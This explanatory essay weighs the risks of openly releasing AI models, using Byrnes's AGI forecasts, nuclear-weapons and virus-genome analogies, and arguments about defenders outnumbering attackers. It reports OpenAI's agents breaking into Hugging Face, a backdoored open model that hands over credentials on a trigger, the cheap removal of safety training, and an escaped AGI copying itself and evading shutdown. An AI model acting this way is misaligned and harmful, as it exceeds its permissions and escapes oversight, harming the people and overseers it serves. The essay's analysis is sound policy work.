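*Foom & Doom 1*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, describes an extreme version of this possibility. Byrnes expects general AI to come from a method that has yet to be discovered and is closer to the way the human brain learns, rather than from language models. He guesses that this method could train a human-level system from scratch on something like one consumer gaming processor, with a thousandth of the computing that developers used to train language models in 2022.

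His main evidence is the brain. He describes its outer part, the cortex, as a more or less uniform learning system, and points out that the design of the whole brain has to fit in a fairly small genome. Humans evolved little after they separated from chimpanzees, yet they went on to invent farming, science and rockets with the same brain. He concludes that there is a powerful and fairly simple way of learning that nobody has worked out yet.

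Byrnes thinks most of the work is in getting such a method to do anything impressive at all. After that, he expects superintelligence to take zero to 30 person-years of further research and arrive within two years, perhaps much sooner. He says *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast written as a story, assumes millions of person-years for the same progress. He thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could use the method once people know how it works.

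Some people object that companies would already have found such a valuable method. Byrnes admits that sudden breakthroughs in very profitable technologies are rare, but he notes that nobody put wheels on suitcases for a long time, and that researchers were confused about cause and effect for decades before Judea Pearl and others supplied a simple framework. Others say that language models will reach superintelligence first. He disagrees but doesn't argue the point, and he expects events to settle it quite soon. To those who say a new method would just be another kind of machine learning, he replies that kinds of machine learning can differ enormously in what they need and how they behave. If language models discover the new method themselves, which he doubts, he thinks the world that follows would be just as dangerous.

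Byrnes's estimate of 30 person-years also conflicts with the history of language models, which seem to have improved through many separate advances over many years. In a passage he added in July 2026, he calls this history somewhat misleading. To the extent that it is true, he attributes it to language models needing huge amounts of data and computing, which he says a brain-like system would not need.

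The brain shows that an efficient general learner is possible, but not that people will find one soon, or that their first working version will be as efficient as a design that evolution refined over a very long time. Byrnes says that his hardware figure rests largely on his own opinions about what the brain computes. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he treats the brain's computing as an upper bound, but mentions a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus that puts the requirement orders of magnitude above his estimate. He also estimates that more than 95 per cent of people working on AI safety and governance expect language models to lead smoothly to superintelligence.

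Some recent evidence counts against his view that language models are mere research aids, comparable to a search engine. Epoch AI found that 6 per cent of the mathematics preprints posted in August 2026 credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Mathematics may suit AI unusually well, since a proof is easier to check than most research. On the other hand, not every important system has needed a large budget. Pilz and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ operations. The 1,000 chips in the worked example could do that in about four minutes, though AlphaFold does only one kind of task.

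Byrnes's scenario supports the original argument about open source much more than the later one about open weights. If language models are the wrong kind of system, someone who holds the weights of a good one is hardly closer to general AI. Byrnes thinks the dangerous work is being done by researchers who experiment with small models and post their papers and code online. He thinks a deliberate slowdown is possible only if one group is far ahead and keeps its algorithms secret while it tests, and even then he expects the slowdown to gain months at best. Publishing the method would remove that option, as Alexander feared in 2015, but a ban on releasing the weights of language models would not stop researchers from publishing it.

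### Cheap improvements to open models

Even if language models are the right kind of system, improving one may not require a run on the scale of Grok 4's. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models…*, a forum post, criticises forecasts such as *AI 2027* for ignoring open models. In the comments, a reader who had experimented with open models described DeepScaleR, a model small enough to run on a personal computer. Its developers spent about $4,500 training it to reason step by step, and it could then compete with frontier models at school mathematics. At $2 an hour each, $4,500 would rent 1,000 H100s for a little over two hours.

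The reader found the model "hilariously awful" at everything else, so it was far from a general advance. But once leading companies had shown that models could learn to reason, other developers copied the broader technique within months, some for less than $5,000. The reader worried that a single good paper might one day show people how to turn a medium-sized open model into a weak general AI. The copying shows that a real improvement can cost thousands of dollars instead of hundreds of millions, but one cheap technique that followed a costly demonstration is weak evidence that the final step will be cheap.

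Open models might also do the research themselves. A group with no expert staff could run copies of a model that writes programs, designs experiments and looks for ways to use less computing power. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues already consider the best open models capable of many commercial coding tasks. But the clearest evidence that AI is changing AI research comes from OpenAI, a closed laboratory. Epoch AI reports that use of coding agents by OpenAI's researchers has recently doubled about every month. Coding agents are AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision. The growth in their use may overstate how much more research gets done.

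Automated research would probably help the largest developers most, as Pilz and colleagues point out, because they can run more copies of better models. A company with a million chips can run about a thousand times as many copies of the same model as a group with a thousand chips. The company keeps that advantage as agents become more efficient to run, because the efficiency is available to everyone. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. An automated researcher also needs hardware for its experiments, which already take up most of a leading laboratory's research computing.

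In the same discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued that a one-year lag would make open models irrelevant once AI starts speeding up its own development. If closed models made research ten times as fast, a developer six months behind would lack progress that used to take five years. The post's author replied that many AI researchers do not find this obvious and asked for evidence. Kokotajlo cited the research behind his scenario. His conclusion depends on progress accelerating that much and on nobody releasing the model that speeds it up.

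If a developer did release such a model, and the remaining research needed ingenuity more than experiments, everyone who downloaded it would have the equivalent of a skilled research staff on the same day. Of the possibilities for language models, this is the closest to the original argument. The number of groups that could then finish would depend on how many copies they needed and how long they could afford to run them.

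### Copying the leaders and guessing the recipe

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, can make up for some missing data and expertise, but it is less useful for surpassing the stronger model. Byrnes observes that language models gained their abilities quickly by imitating human writing, but that imitation is limited to what people already know. A model trained on a stronger model's answers would probably face a similar limit at the stronger model's level.

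Closed developers can also limit distillation by refusing some requests, cutting off customers, or keeping their strongest model from the public. They have no such control over an open-weight model, because anyone can run it and generate as many answers as their hardware allows.

Some people doubt that followers need to copy anything. They argue that the main techniques of AI are simple once someone has discovered them, that experts move between companies and talk to one another, and that many engineers already know roughly how to build general AI and lack only the hardware. Similarly, Bergal noted that small teams were reproducing impressive results with far fewer resources than the large organisations that first achieved them. She also doubted that those organisations could keep their software secret from capable and determined outsiders.

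The end of open publication is a rough test of this claim. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* that such secrecy would make open models fall much further behind within a couple of years. They have not, at least compared with the closed models that outsiders can test. Most estimates from 2026 put the lag at four to eight months. Evidently, knowledge has kept spreading or followers have rediscovered it.

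The followers who kept up were mostly well-funded companies with experienced staff. Their success is evidence that secrecy does not hold such companies back for long, but not that a small group could take a step no leader has taken.

If the recipe is common knowledge, release also matters less, because groups with enough hardware could finish without the published model and the rest would still lack the hardware to finish. A careful developer loses most by publishing if the final step takes few resources and starts from a model that other groups could not have made themselves.

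## How far does the comparison with widely distributed nuclear weapons hold?

Opponents of open release often compare it with handing out nuclear weapons, or the plans for them. Some use the comparison to warn about careless builders, others to warn about malicious ones or rival governments. The comparison supports some of these warnings better than others, mainly because a bomb needs material that is extremely hard to make.

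### A bomb made from car parts

Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* begins with an invented history. H. G. Wells predicted atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, and in the story some rich and educated people take him seriously. They fear that the first country with such a bomb will rule the world, so in 1920 they start their own research project. They learn that a bomb requires uranium, which comes from so few places that one country or alliance could control the supply. Their physicists then discover another design that needs only parts from a Model T Ford engine, but any mistake in building one will usually set it off and destroy the hemisphere. To prevent any country from having a monopoly, the group sends instructions to every household in the world, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed.

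Nobody in the story has to be malicious. The first household to make a mistake kills everyone in its half of the world, however sensible the neighbours are. The story therefore closely matches Alexander's argument about Dr. Amoral, his careless builder.

The comparison also gives the bomb two features that real nuclear weapons lack. Its parts are cheap and easy to find, and a mistake usually causes a catastrophe. Few people could try to build the bomb if it still needed uranium, and if a mistake destroyed only the workshop, everyone else would see the first few explosions and stop.

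### "Easy nukes"

Bostrom gives a better-known thought experiment in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). A real atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Bostrom asks what would have happened if Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass were enough to build a bomb.

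In this scenario, Szilard cannot keep the secret for long. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he has to tell them why, which spreads the idea further. If the government bans nuclear physics, the students it expels will wonder why, and some will work it out. Even if it confiscated glass and batteries, plenty of both would remain. Bostrom expects nihilists, extortionists and people who are merely curious to destroy many cities. In his optimistic version, the survivors live without glass or electricity, under constant surveillance, and the authorities execute people on the spot for having banned materials.

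These bombs work as their makers intend, and each destroys one city. The danger comes from the number of people who could build one, because a few of them would want to use it. Bostrom calls people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". Suppose, for illustration, that one in a million people able to build a bomb would use it this way. If nine people can build one, the chance that at least one of them would do so is about 1 in 110,000. If a million can, the chance is 63 per cent. If a hundred million can, about a hundred of them would.

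Bostrom adds that a technology can be hard to use and still threaten civilisation if a single use does enough damage. He imagines a world where five semi-skilled people need a year to make one small nuclear bomb, and most cities would probably survive. But if the same five people could make a germ that would kill billions after one release, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years. The hardware figures suggest that the final step to general AI may be too hard for most people, but a few dozen capable groups might still be too many if one badly built system could kill everyone.

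Bostrom does not claim that any such technology exists, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that none does. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that technology is making mass destruction steadily easier for small groups, and warned against relying too heavily on stronger government as the remedy.

### Hinton's comparison and the replies

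Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio, publicly argued about the comparison. In late 2023, LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, asked on X whether open source could have stopped Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. According to Benzinga's *Let's Open Source Nuclear Weapons Too*, Hinton replied, "Let's open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer", and added that the good side would always have bigger ones. LeCun answered that he could not see the relevance, because AI is designed to make people smarter, not to destroy cities.

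Hinton repeated the point at a conference in Toronto in February 2024. *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says* (Balakrishnan and McIntyre, 2024) reports his remark that open-sourcing big models was "like being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", a chain of electronics shops, because bad actors could then adapt them. He explained his reasoning more clearly in a speech that August, covered in *The Godfather of AI weighs in on engineering controls for superintelligent AI* (Buntz, 2024). Training a large model can cost more than $100 million, which few criminal groups could pay. Once a company publishes the weights, criminals only have to pay for fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model to a new purpose.

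Hinton's version is therefore about malicious people misusing an existing model. It could be right even if nobody who downloads a model can take the final step to general AI.

LeCun's reply is about purpose, and he repeated it on a panel in Cannes, where he called the comparison "ridiculous". Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics, also objected there, according to *AI vs. Nuclear Weapons* (Wodecki, 2024). She said that a nuclear weapon is one application of a wider technology, whereas AI has many applications. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which had called for a pause in AI development, answered that he was talking about a possible disaster, not a certain one.

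Bombs and AI models have different purposes, which weakens any suggestion that the two are equally harmful. This difference does not refute Alexander's argument, because the people in his story could all have wanted the bomb made from car parts for peaceful excavation and still have blown up the hemisphere. Rossi's objection is more useful as a reason to compare AI with nuclear technology as a whole. Governments share reactors and medical isotopes quite widely, under inspection, and guard uranium enrichment much more closely. That precedent supports neither publishing everything nor banning all release.

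LeCun's deeper disagreement is about how dangerous AI is. In AsianFin's *Meta AI Chief Says Artificial Intelligence is Not a Nuclear Bomb*, he says that current AI is not very dangerous and that he would still favour open release if it became powerful enough to affect humanity. In a United Nations speech transcribed in Belshaw's (2026) *On the importance of Open Source AI*, he argued that restricting access to AI for security reasons is like restricting the printing press in the fifteenth century. He thought people had greatly exaggerated the risk of AI-assisted hacking and biological weapons, and that a few companies controlling everyone's information was a greater danger. The printing press is a good comparison if AI mainly gives people access to knowledge, but a poor one if AI acts on its own, because a book's errors have no effect until somebody reads them.

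Hinton himself has since pointed out two weaknesses in the comparison. In a 2025 podcast interview, One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop*, he said that AI is mostly good, while nuclear weapons are only good for blowing things up. He also said that AI is much harder to monitor, because no country will let another inspect all its servers. He concluded that no treaty could stop AI development, and hoped that the people with the most resources would build benevolent AIs to keep malicious ones under control. That is fairly close to the idea he had mocked in 2023, except that he was relying on a few well-resourced developers instead of everyone.

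### "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?"

Vinod Khosla, an investor whose firm had put $50 million into OpenAI, used the comparison to make a point about China. In March 2024 he asked fellow investor Marc Andreessen whether Andreessen would open-source the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Confino (2024) reported in *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker* that Khosla considered AI a "tech economic war" that the United States had to win.

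Andreessen replied by taking the comparison literally. If AI in 2024 were like atomic research in 1943, he wrote, laboratories would need strict vetting, constant internal surveillance and armed guards. He likened OpenAI's security to Swiss cheese and assumed that China was already copying American AI research every night. On this reasoning, the government should nationalise OpenAI at once. Hetzner (2024), in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the 'security equivalent of swiss cheese'*, explains that Andreessen did not want this, but was trying to show that people who invoke the Manhattan Project do not accept what the comparison implies. Andreessen then called every part of the argument absurd, first because "AI isn't nukes, it's math".

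His reply does expose an inconsistency, since a company that refuses to publish its models for national security reasons but protects them poorly gets little security from the refusal. But better protection would fix this, and Khosla agreed that the government should require it for the most advanced AI. The argument that AI is mathematics doesn't help much either, because most of the work of designing an atomic bomb is also mathematics and physics. In the 1960s, the American government tested how much of that work an outsider could do.

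### The Nth Country Experiment

By 1960, four countries had tested nuclear weapons, and American analysts worried about the "Nth country problem", the possibility that an unknown number of others would follow. In 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began an experiment to see whether a few physicists could design a bomb without access to secrets. The National Security Archive (2025) has published declassified records of the experiment.

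The laboratory chose two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. A third, Robert Selden, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use the laboratory's computers and read anything unclassified, including a large literature on explosives, shock waves and reactors that had appeared since 1945, but they had to avoid all classified information. They communicated with their supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer through a facial expression. They still needed security clearances, because American law would treat whatever they designed as secret.

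They chose to design a plutonium bomb, partly because it was a more interesting problem. They admitted that they could have designed a uranium bomb like the one dropped on Hiroshima much sooner, and two reviewers commented that a real government might care more about quick results. They had a complete first design by the end of 1965 and finished the report on their final design a year later, after about three person-years of work. Dobson recalled that James Frank, an experienced weapons designer at the laboratory, told them the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. It was too big for a missile but would have fitted in an aeroplane or a truck.

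The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, describes the result as an official finding that essentially no secrets were left in nuclear weapons design. That is largely why the experiment attracted attention, but it had limits. The physicists did not think they could design a credible thermonuclear weapon, a far more powerful kind, without testing it. Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done the same, since these three were in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. The experiment also left out engineering and manufacture, and Frank doubted that even stolen blueprints would pass on the understanding of the people who drew them.

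Above all, the physicists had no plutonium. Their report estimated that building a reactor and the plants to process its fuel would cost about $60 million at the prices of the time. Running them would cost another $10 million a year and take several hundred people. Although three people could design a bomb, only a government or an organization of similar size could make the material for it. The National Security Archive still considers access to that material the most important barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. Selden later said that a terrorist group might be able to build a bomb if it had great technical skill and a lot of resources.

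In AI, published code and papers are like the bomb design, and computing power is like the plutonium. Trained weights are closer to a working device than a blueprint, because their developer has already used the computing power needed to make them. As Hinton said, the main barrier is gone for a criminal who wants to use the model as it is. A group that wants to build something better still needs a lot of computing power, unless the final step takes little.

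Computing power is also a weaker barrier than plutonium. People can rent it by the hour, and the amount they need for a given result falls every year.

### Nine nuclear states

In 1963, President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. The usual count today is nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never officially confirmed its arsenal. Bostrom gave the same count in 2019 and attributed the low number partly to treaties and other efforts to stop the spread. As far as anyone knows, only states have ever had nuclear weapons.

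Alexander thought this record was fairly good. He wrote that the United States was once the only country with the bomb and, apart from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, mostly failed to use its advantage. The Soviet Union stole the plans, other countries followed, and now "things are pretty okay". He used this to argue against publishing AI to prevent a monopoly, since the nuclear monopoly had been short and the world had survived it. But a defender of openness can reply that the world also survived the bomb's later spread to poor, hostile and secretive governments.

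Neither side can take much reassurance from 81 years without another nuclear attack. Even if the risk had been 1 per cent every year, the chance of avoiding one for that long would have been 44 per cent. Bostrom reports that the two superpowers together had about 70,000 warheads in 1986, and that historians still dispute how much luck it took to avoid using them.

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether the spread of nuclear weapons makes war less likely. Kenneth Waltz claimed in 1981 that more nuclear states "may be better". He reasoned that leaders start wars when they expect to win with bearable losses. Even an aggressive leader can see that attacking a nuclear-armed country might bring unbearable losses, and a country does not need a large arsenal to pose that threat. Waltz also expected the weapons to spread slowly, which would give each new owner time to learn caution.

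Scott Sagan replied that military organisations control these weapons and do not behave like one sensible person. Officers may favour attacking a rival before it is fully armed, fail to protect their own weapons from a first strike, or follow routines that make accidents more likely. He had studied the American arsenal and found a long series of dangerous mishaps, even though the country was wealthy and took safety seriously, and he expected newer nuclear states to do worse.

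India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and fought a limited war the following year. Waltz thought the war stayed small because both sides had the bomb. Sagan stressed that two nuclear powers had gone to war at all.

Waltz's argument is hard to apply to AI models that anyone can download. Deterrence works when a government knows who attacked it and can strike back at something they value. Neither is likely with an anonymous group, and threats would not stop Dr. Amoral, who expects no disaster. Waltz's reasoning might apply if only a few states had advanced AI, but that is very different from open release. Sagan's argument extends to AI more easily, since it is about capable, well-meaning organisations that make mistakes. It would also count against a race between closed laboratories, even if none of them published anything.

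The proliferation record is therefore a poor test of the stories about household bombs. The world has survived nine nuclear states, but they acquired their weapons over about sixty years and first had to make or obtain a very scarce material.

### Feature by feature

| Feature | Nuclear weapon | Openly released AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of another copy | High, since each needs its own plutonium or uranium | Almost nothing |
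| Scarce inputs | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Little hardware to run a copy, far more to train a better model |
| Ease of detection | Reactors, enrichment plants and test explosions are hard to hide | Large data centres are visible, but private copies are not |
| Peaceful uses | Almost none for the bomb, many for nuclear technology | Very many |
| Defence | Mostly the threat of retaliation | Uncertain, though defenders can use the same model |
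| Recall | A state can dismantle its weapons | Nobody can recall the copies |
| Main danger | Deliberate use, or war through a false alarm | Misuse now, and perhaps loss of control of general AI |

In some respects the comparison understates the risk of open release. South Africa built a small nuclear arsenal and then dismantled it, and inspectors could check its records and materials. No developer can do the same with a model that thousands of people have copied. Developers also can't rely on a model's safety training, because users can remove it. AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025) notes that people removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for about $200 in server fees.

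In other respects the comparison overstates the danger of release. Most people who download a model use it for ordinary work and would lose a useful tool if developers withheld it, whereas a nuclear warhead has no ordinary use. The models released so far are also far less destructive than a nuclear bomb.

AI Frontiers makes a more careful comparison, likening the release of a general AI to sending leading American experts in nuclear technology, virology and computer security to North Korea. The United States already has such experts, so it would gain little, while its enemies would gain a lot. This comparison avoids LeCun's objection, because an expert is useful for many purposes. But the Nth Country Experiment suggests that expertise was not the main thing a would-be nuclear state lacked. Free expertise adds most to the danger in fields where the other inputs are cheap, such as hacking.

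### Published virus genomes

A published virus genome resembles an open AI model more closely than a bomb does. In October 2005, scientists finished publishing the genetic sequence of the influenza virus that killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, and another team reported that it had reconstructed the virus. In the *New York Times*, the technologists Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy called the sequence the design of a weapon of mass destruction. They thought publishing it was more dangerous than publishing the design of an atomic bomb, because making the virus would require no plutonium or enriched uranium and the virus could kill more people. Supporters of publication replied that other scientists needed the sequence to recognise dangerous strains and develop vaccines. A US government advisory board had reviewed the work and supported publishing it.

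Like an AI model, a virus's genome is free to copy, useful to honest researchers and impossible to withdraw once published. The virus also fits Bostrom's example of the five-person team and the germ, because it spreads by itself and one release could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Since that release could be accidental, the comparison applies to careless builders as well as malicious ones.

More than twenty years later, no known attack has used the 1918 virus. This may be because few people have the necessary skill and equipment, or because those who have them do not want to cause a pandemic. If the first explanation is right, making the work easier would raise the risk of an attack. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton predicts that AI will soon make it relatively easy to design viruses like the one that causes Covid, and that published weights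 will make it easier still.

Someone who has a virus's genome must still have the DNA made, and others can intervene at that step. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies should make DNA to order, so that people cannot buy their own machines. Someone who has downloaded an AI model can run it without any such company's permission. But a group that needs a very large amount of hardware to improve the model will probably have to rent it, and cloud companies could then check their customers much as DNA companies could.

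AI Frontiers also compares a released general AI to invasive species such as the cane toad, which people introduced to new places and then could not remove. This comparison adds the possibility that the system spreads without anyone's help. To do so, it would have to find computers to run on, pay for them or break into them, and avoid removal. The comparison therefore hardly applies to an ordinary open-weight model, which stops when its user switches off the computer.

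### Cheap parts and a catastrophic mistake

Alexander's car-part bomb is so dangerous because many people can build it *and* a mistake is usually catastrophic. If a million households each run a 1 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe, at least one catastrophe is practically certain. If each household's risk is one in a billion, the total risk is about 0.1 per cent.

People dispute whether AI meets either condition. The disagreement about cost is partly a matter of measurement. If the final step needs as much hardware as today's largest training runs, general AI is not much like a bomb made from car parts. The comparison fits if Byrnes is right that one gaming processor could be enough.

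There is much less evidence about what would happen if someone built general AI badly, since nobody has built it. Alexander expected a rapid jump in capability to turn an ordinary programming error into an irreversible disaster. LeCun thinks people will be able to make such systems safe as they develop them.

Scientists seriously underestimated the explosion in Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. They predicted 6 megatons, or 8 at most, but it reached 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. During the Second World War, other scientists had correctly calculated that an atomic explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere. Bostrom thinks it was lucky that the mistake was in the calculation about lithium rather than the one about the atmosphere.

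In Alexander's story, the first serious mistake destroys half the world, so there are no warnings. Castle Bravo, by contrast, was a disaster that people could survive and learn from, and so was the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. The break-in showed that experienced developers can lose control of what their systems do, but the damage was limited. If AI failures keep getting worse gradually, developers and governments will have warnings to act on.

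Secrecy would not necessarily prevent such a mistake either. Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project's scientists had found a 1 per cent chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and needed ten more years to be sure. He thinks the project's leaders might have tested the bomb anyway, for fear that Germany would build one first. The higher the chance that a badly built general AI would be catastrophic, the less it matters whether the few leading laboratories publish. If ten closed laboratories each had an independent 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so is 99.9 per cent. Keeping the research secret would then make almost no difference, and the risk would be a reason for nobody to build general AI yet.

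## Would the many well-intentioned users contain the few malicious ones?

In a 2015 interview discussed in Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?*, OpenAI co-founder Altman answered the question about Dr. Evil by saying that most people are good and that "the collective force of humanity can contain the bad elements". He expected many AIs to restrain bad actors similarly. Musk, another co-founder, whom Bostrom quotes, thought the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group would have a superpower of its own. If they were right, a release that helps a few malicious people also gives everyone else the means to stop them.

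### The case for containment

Altman was comparing many AIs with a single AI far more powerful than any other. He worried that nothing could counteract that one AI if it went wrong or a malicious person got hold of it. This is a good reason to want several strong AIs controlled by different groups, but half a dozen competing companies could provide that without publishing their models. The case for open release also requires that the thousandth or millionth person to get a model adds more to defence than to attack.

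In the 2010 LessWrong thread, the defender of open source suggested that ordinary users who run good AI software can build better protections and anticipate attacks. On this view, they would be badly placed if a company kept the software secret on its own servers and its AI turned against them.

The idea now has wide support in the software industry. In July 2026, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 270 had signed by 3 August, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Musk said it had his "full support" (Ergocun, *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models*, 2026). The signatories accept that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparable models to detect and simulate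 attacks. They also point out that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Many signatories have a commercial interest in the issue because they build or sell products that use open models.

The best example for their side came from the same month. AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026) reported that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face said it had to defend itself with a Chinese open-weight model because closed models restrict cybersecurity work. The open model was probably weaker than the agents it was helping to stop, which suggests that defenders do not always need the best model. But a closed developer could solve the same problem by giving trusted defenders a less restricted version. Hugging Face's business also depends on hosting open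 models, so it has an interest in telling the story this way.

Openness may also help people find flaws in the models themselves. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that Guillaume Princen, who runs Anthropic's international business, said open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation replied that every model has vulnerabilities, and that people can fix the ones they can see. A company can fix its own copy this way, but an attacker has no reason to install the improved version.

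### How many attacks defenders would have to stop

Good users probably vastly outnumber bad ones, but the ratio matters less than how many attacks the good users can stop and how much harm the remaining attacks do.

Suppose malicious people make 1,000 attempts to cause some harm, and defenders have a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping each one. On average, one attempt succeeds, and the chance of at least one success is 63 per cent. Containment has worked well if that success is a fraud that costs a company a million dollars, but it has failed if the success is an engineered pandemic. Reducing the chance of any success to 1 per cent would require defenders to have a 99.999 per cent chance of stopping each attempt.

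Altman's comparison with ordinary life works for harms that people can survive and repair. Societies tolerate some theft and fraud, and catch many offenders afterwards. The open letter's argument about cybersecurity also mostly concerns such harms.

The LessWrong commenter who opposed open source in 2010 had the second kind in mind. By the commenter's estimates, the four conditions needed for openness to protect people had a 0.2 per cent chance of all holding if they were independent. The chance could be higher if the conditions tend to hold together, but it could not exceed 5 per cent, the commenter's estimate for the least likely condition, a stable balance between competing AIs. The low figure therefore depends heavily on the commenter's pessimism about that balance.

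The commenter's opponent disagreed with most of this and thought open source would spread power more evenly. He pointed to the software industry, where many of the worst abuses seemed to him to come from companies that kept their code private. The commenter replied that this reversed cause and effect, because organisations inclined to abuse their customers do not publish their code.

The two also used different standards. The commenter required openness to prevent a disaster, while the opponent required only that it make one less likely. Not all four conditions are necessary to meet the opponent's standard.

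One of the four conditions, that everyone shares their work, has clearly failed because the leading companies keep their best models closed. But this may help defenders. In 2026, most secret improvements to AI belong to large companies that try to keep hackers off their services. If those companies keep control of their models and let defenders use them, defenders can have better models than attackers.

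### Copies of one model can fail together

Bostrom gave several reasons to doubt that a large number of AIs would keep one another in check. One is that they may all have the same flaw. Suppose 100 organisations each rely on an AI to block a certain attack, and each AI has a 5 per cent chance of a flaw that lets the attack through. If the AIs are unrelated, about five will fail. If they are copies of one model, there is a 5 per cent chance that all 100 will fail.

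Openness makes such similarity more likely because developers can reuse the same code. It may also increase the number of developers, so Bostrom thought its overall effect on diversity was unclear. He added that different AIs can interact in ways nobody planned, as simple trading programs did in the 2010 Flash Crash, a sudden fall in American share prices.

He also questioned whether AIs that restrained each other would protect humans. Modern humans long competed with one another, and this did not protect the other human-like species that lived at the same time.

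Bostrom did describe a world in which Altman's idea might work. Different developers would give their AIs different goals, and no AI or alliance of AIs would be strong enough to seize control. The AIs would compete to offer people good terms, much as companies do. He thought this arrangement might require a state powerful enough to enforce the law on the AIs. Without one, humans could end up seeking safety by siding with a stronger power, as small principalities did in seventeenth-century Europe.

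Security researchers have since shown how users of open models could acquire a shared flaw. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), the company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a copy of an open model from Alibaba. The altered model behaved normally until it saw a trigger, then handed over a software project's credentials. The researchers thought almost none of the security tools companies now use would detect this. If someone published such a copy and it became popular, the well-intentioned users would be its victims.

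Microsoft and Nvidia recommend checking a digital signature, which confirms that a file matches the one its developer published. This protects against later tampering, but not against a flaw already in the original.

### Whether a fix can keep up

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe examined when publication helps defenders more than attackers. Publication does little for attackers if they would have got the knowledge anyway or cannot use it. It helps defenders if many people will work on a fix, a good fix exists, and the fix can spread easily.

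Software flaws often meet these conditions. A company can usually write a patch and send it to millions of computers at little cost, which is one reason security researchers customarily disclose flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe warned against assuming that the same custom suits AI. Many possible misuses of AI, such as manipulation, exploit people and institutions, which can't be fixed with a software patch.

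Bostrom's worst case is a technology with no affordable defence, such as a destructive microorganism that is cheap to engineer. Once many people could make such a microorganism, somebody would probably release it, and well-intentioned people with the same technology could not stop it from spreading.

How much defenders gain from a lead also depends on how quickly fixes are installed. Suppose a closed model finds a set of software flaws six months before the release of an open model that can find the same ones. If half of the remaining vulnerable systems are patched every two months, an eighth are still vulnerable when the open model comes out. If patching half of them takes a year, 71 per cent are still vulnerable. The same lead therefore helps a company that updates its software automatically much more than it helps a hospital with old equipment.

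Defenders have other difficulties even in software. Zhang notes that an attacker needs only one successful exploit, while a defender has to guard against all of them. AI tools also make mistakes, so an organisation with important systems may not trust them to act alone, while an attacker who tries a thousand targets can accept many mistakes. Zhang reports early polling in which experts leaned towards thinking AI would favour attackers, at least in the short term. In the longer term, defenders have the advantage of being able to find and remove flaws in their own software before releasing it.

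In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Steven Byrnes (2022) considered a harder opponent, a general AI that has escaped from somebody careless. He doubted that people who already had general AIs under control could stop it. An escaped AI could steal money, break into computers and copy itself without caring about the damage. Its opponents would have to obey laws, respect other people's property and persuade governments to act, and they might not trust their own AIs enough to let them respond quickly. Even if ten million law-abiding people owned a general AI, none of them would have the authority to shut down a stranger's data centre.

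This part of Byrnes's argument assumes that an escaped AI could do a great deal of harm before anyone stopped it, but it does not depend on his view that general AI will run on a gaming computer. If early systems are clumsy and need a large data centre, their owners and the cloud companies would have a better chance of stopping them.

### Safeguards and marginal risk

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but with enough effort, users can remove the safeguards from any released model, as Casper and colleagues conclude in their 2026 review of open problems. Microsoft and Nvidia similarly concede, in joint guidance quoted by Help Net Security, that a provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" once other people hold the weights.

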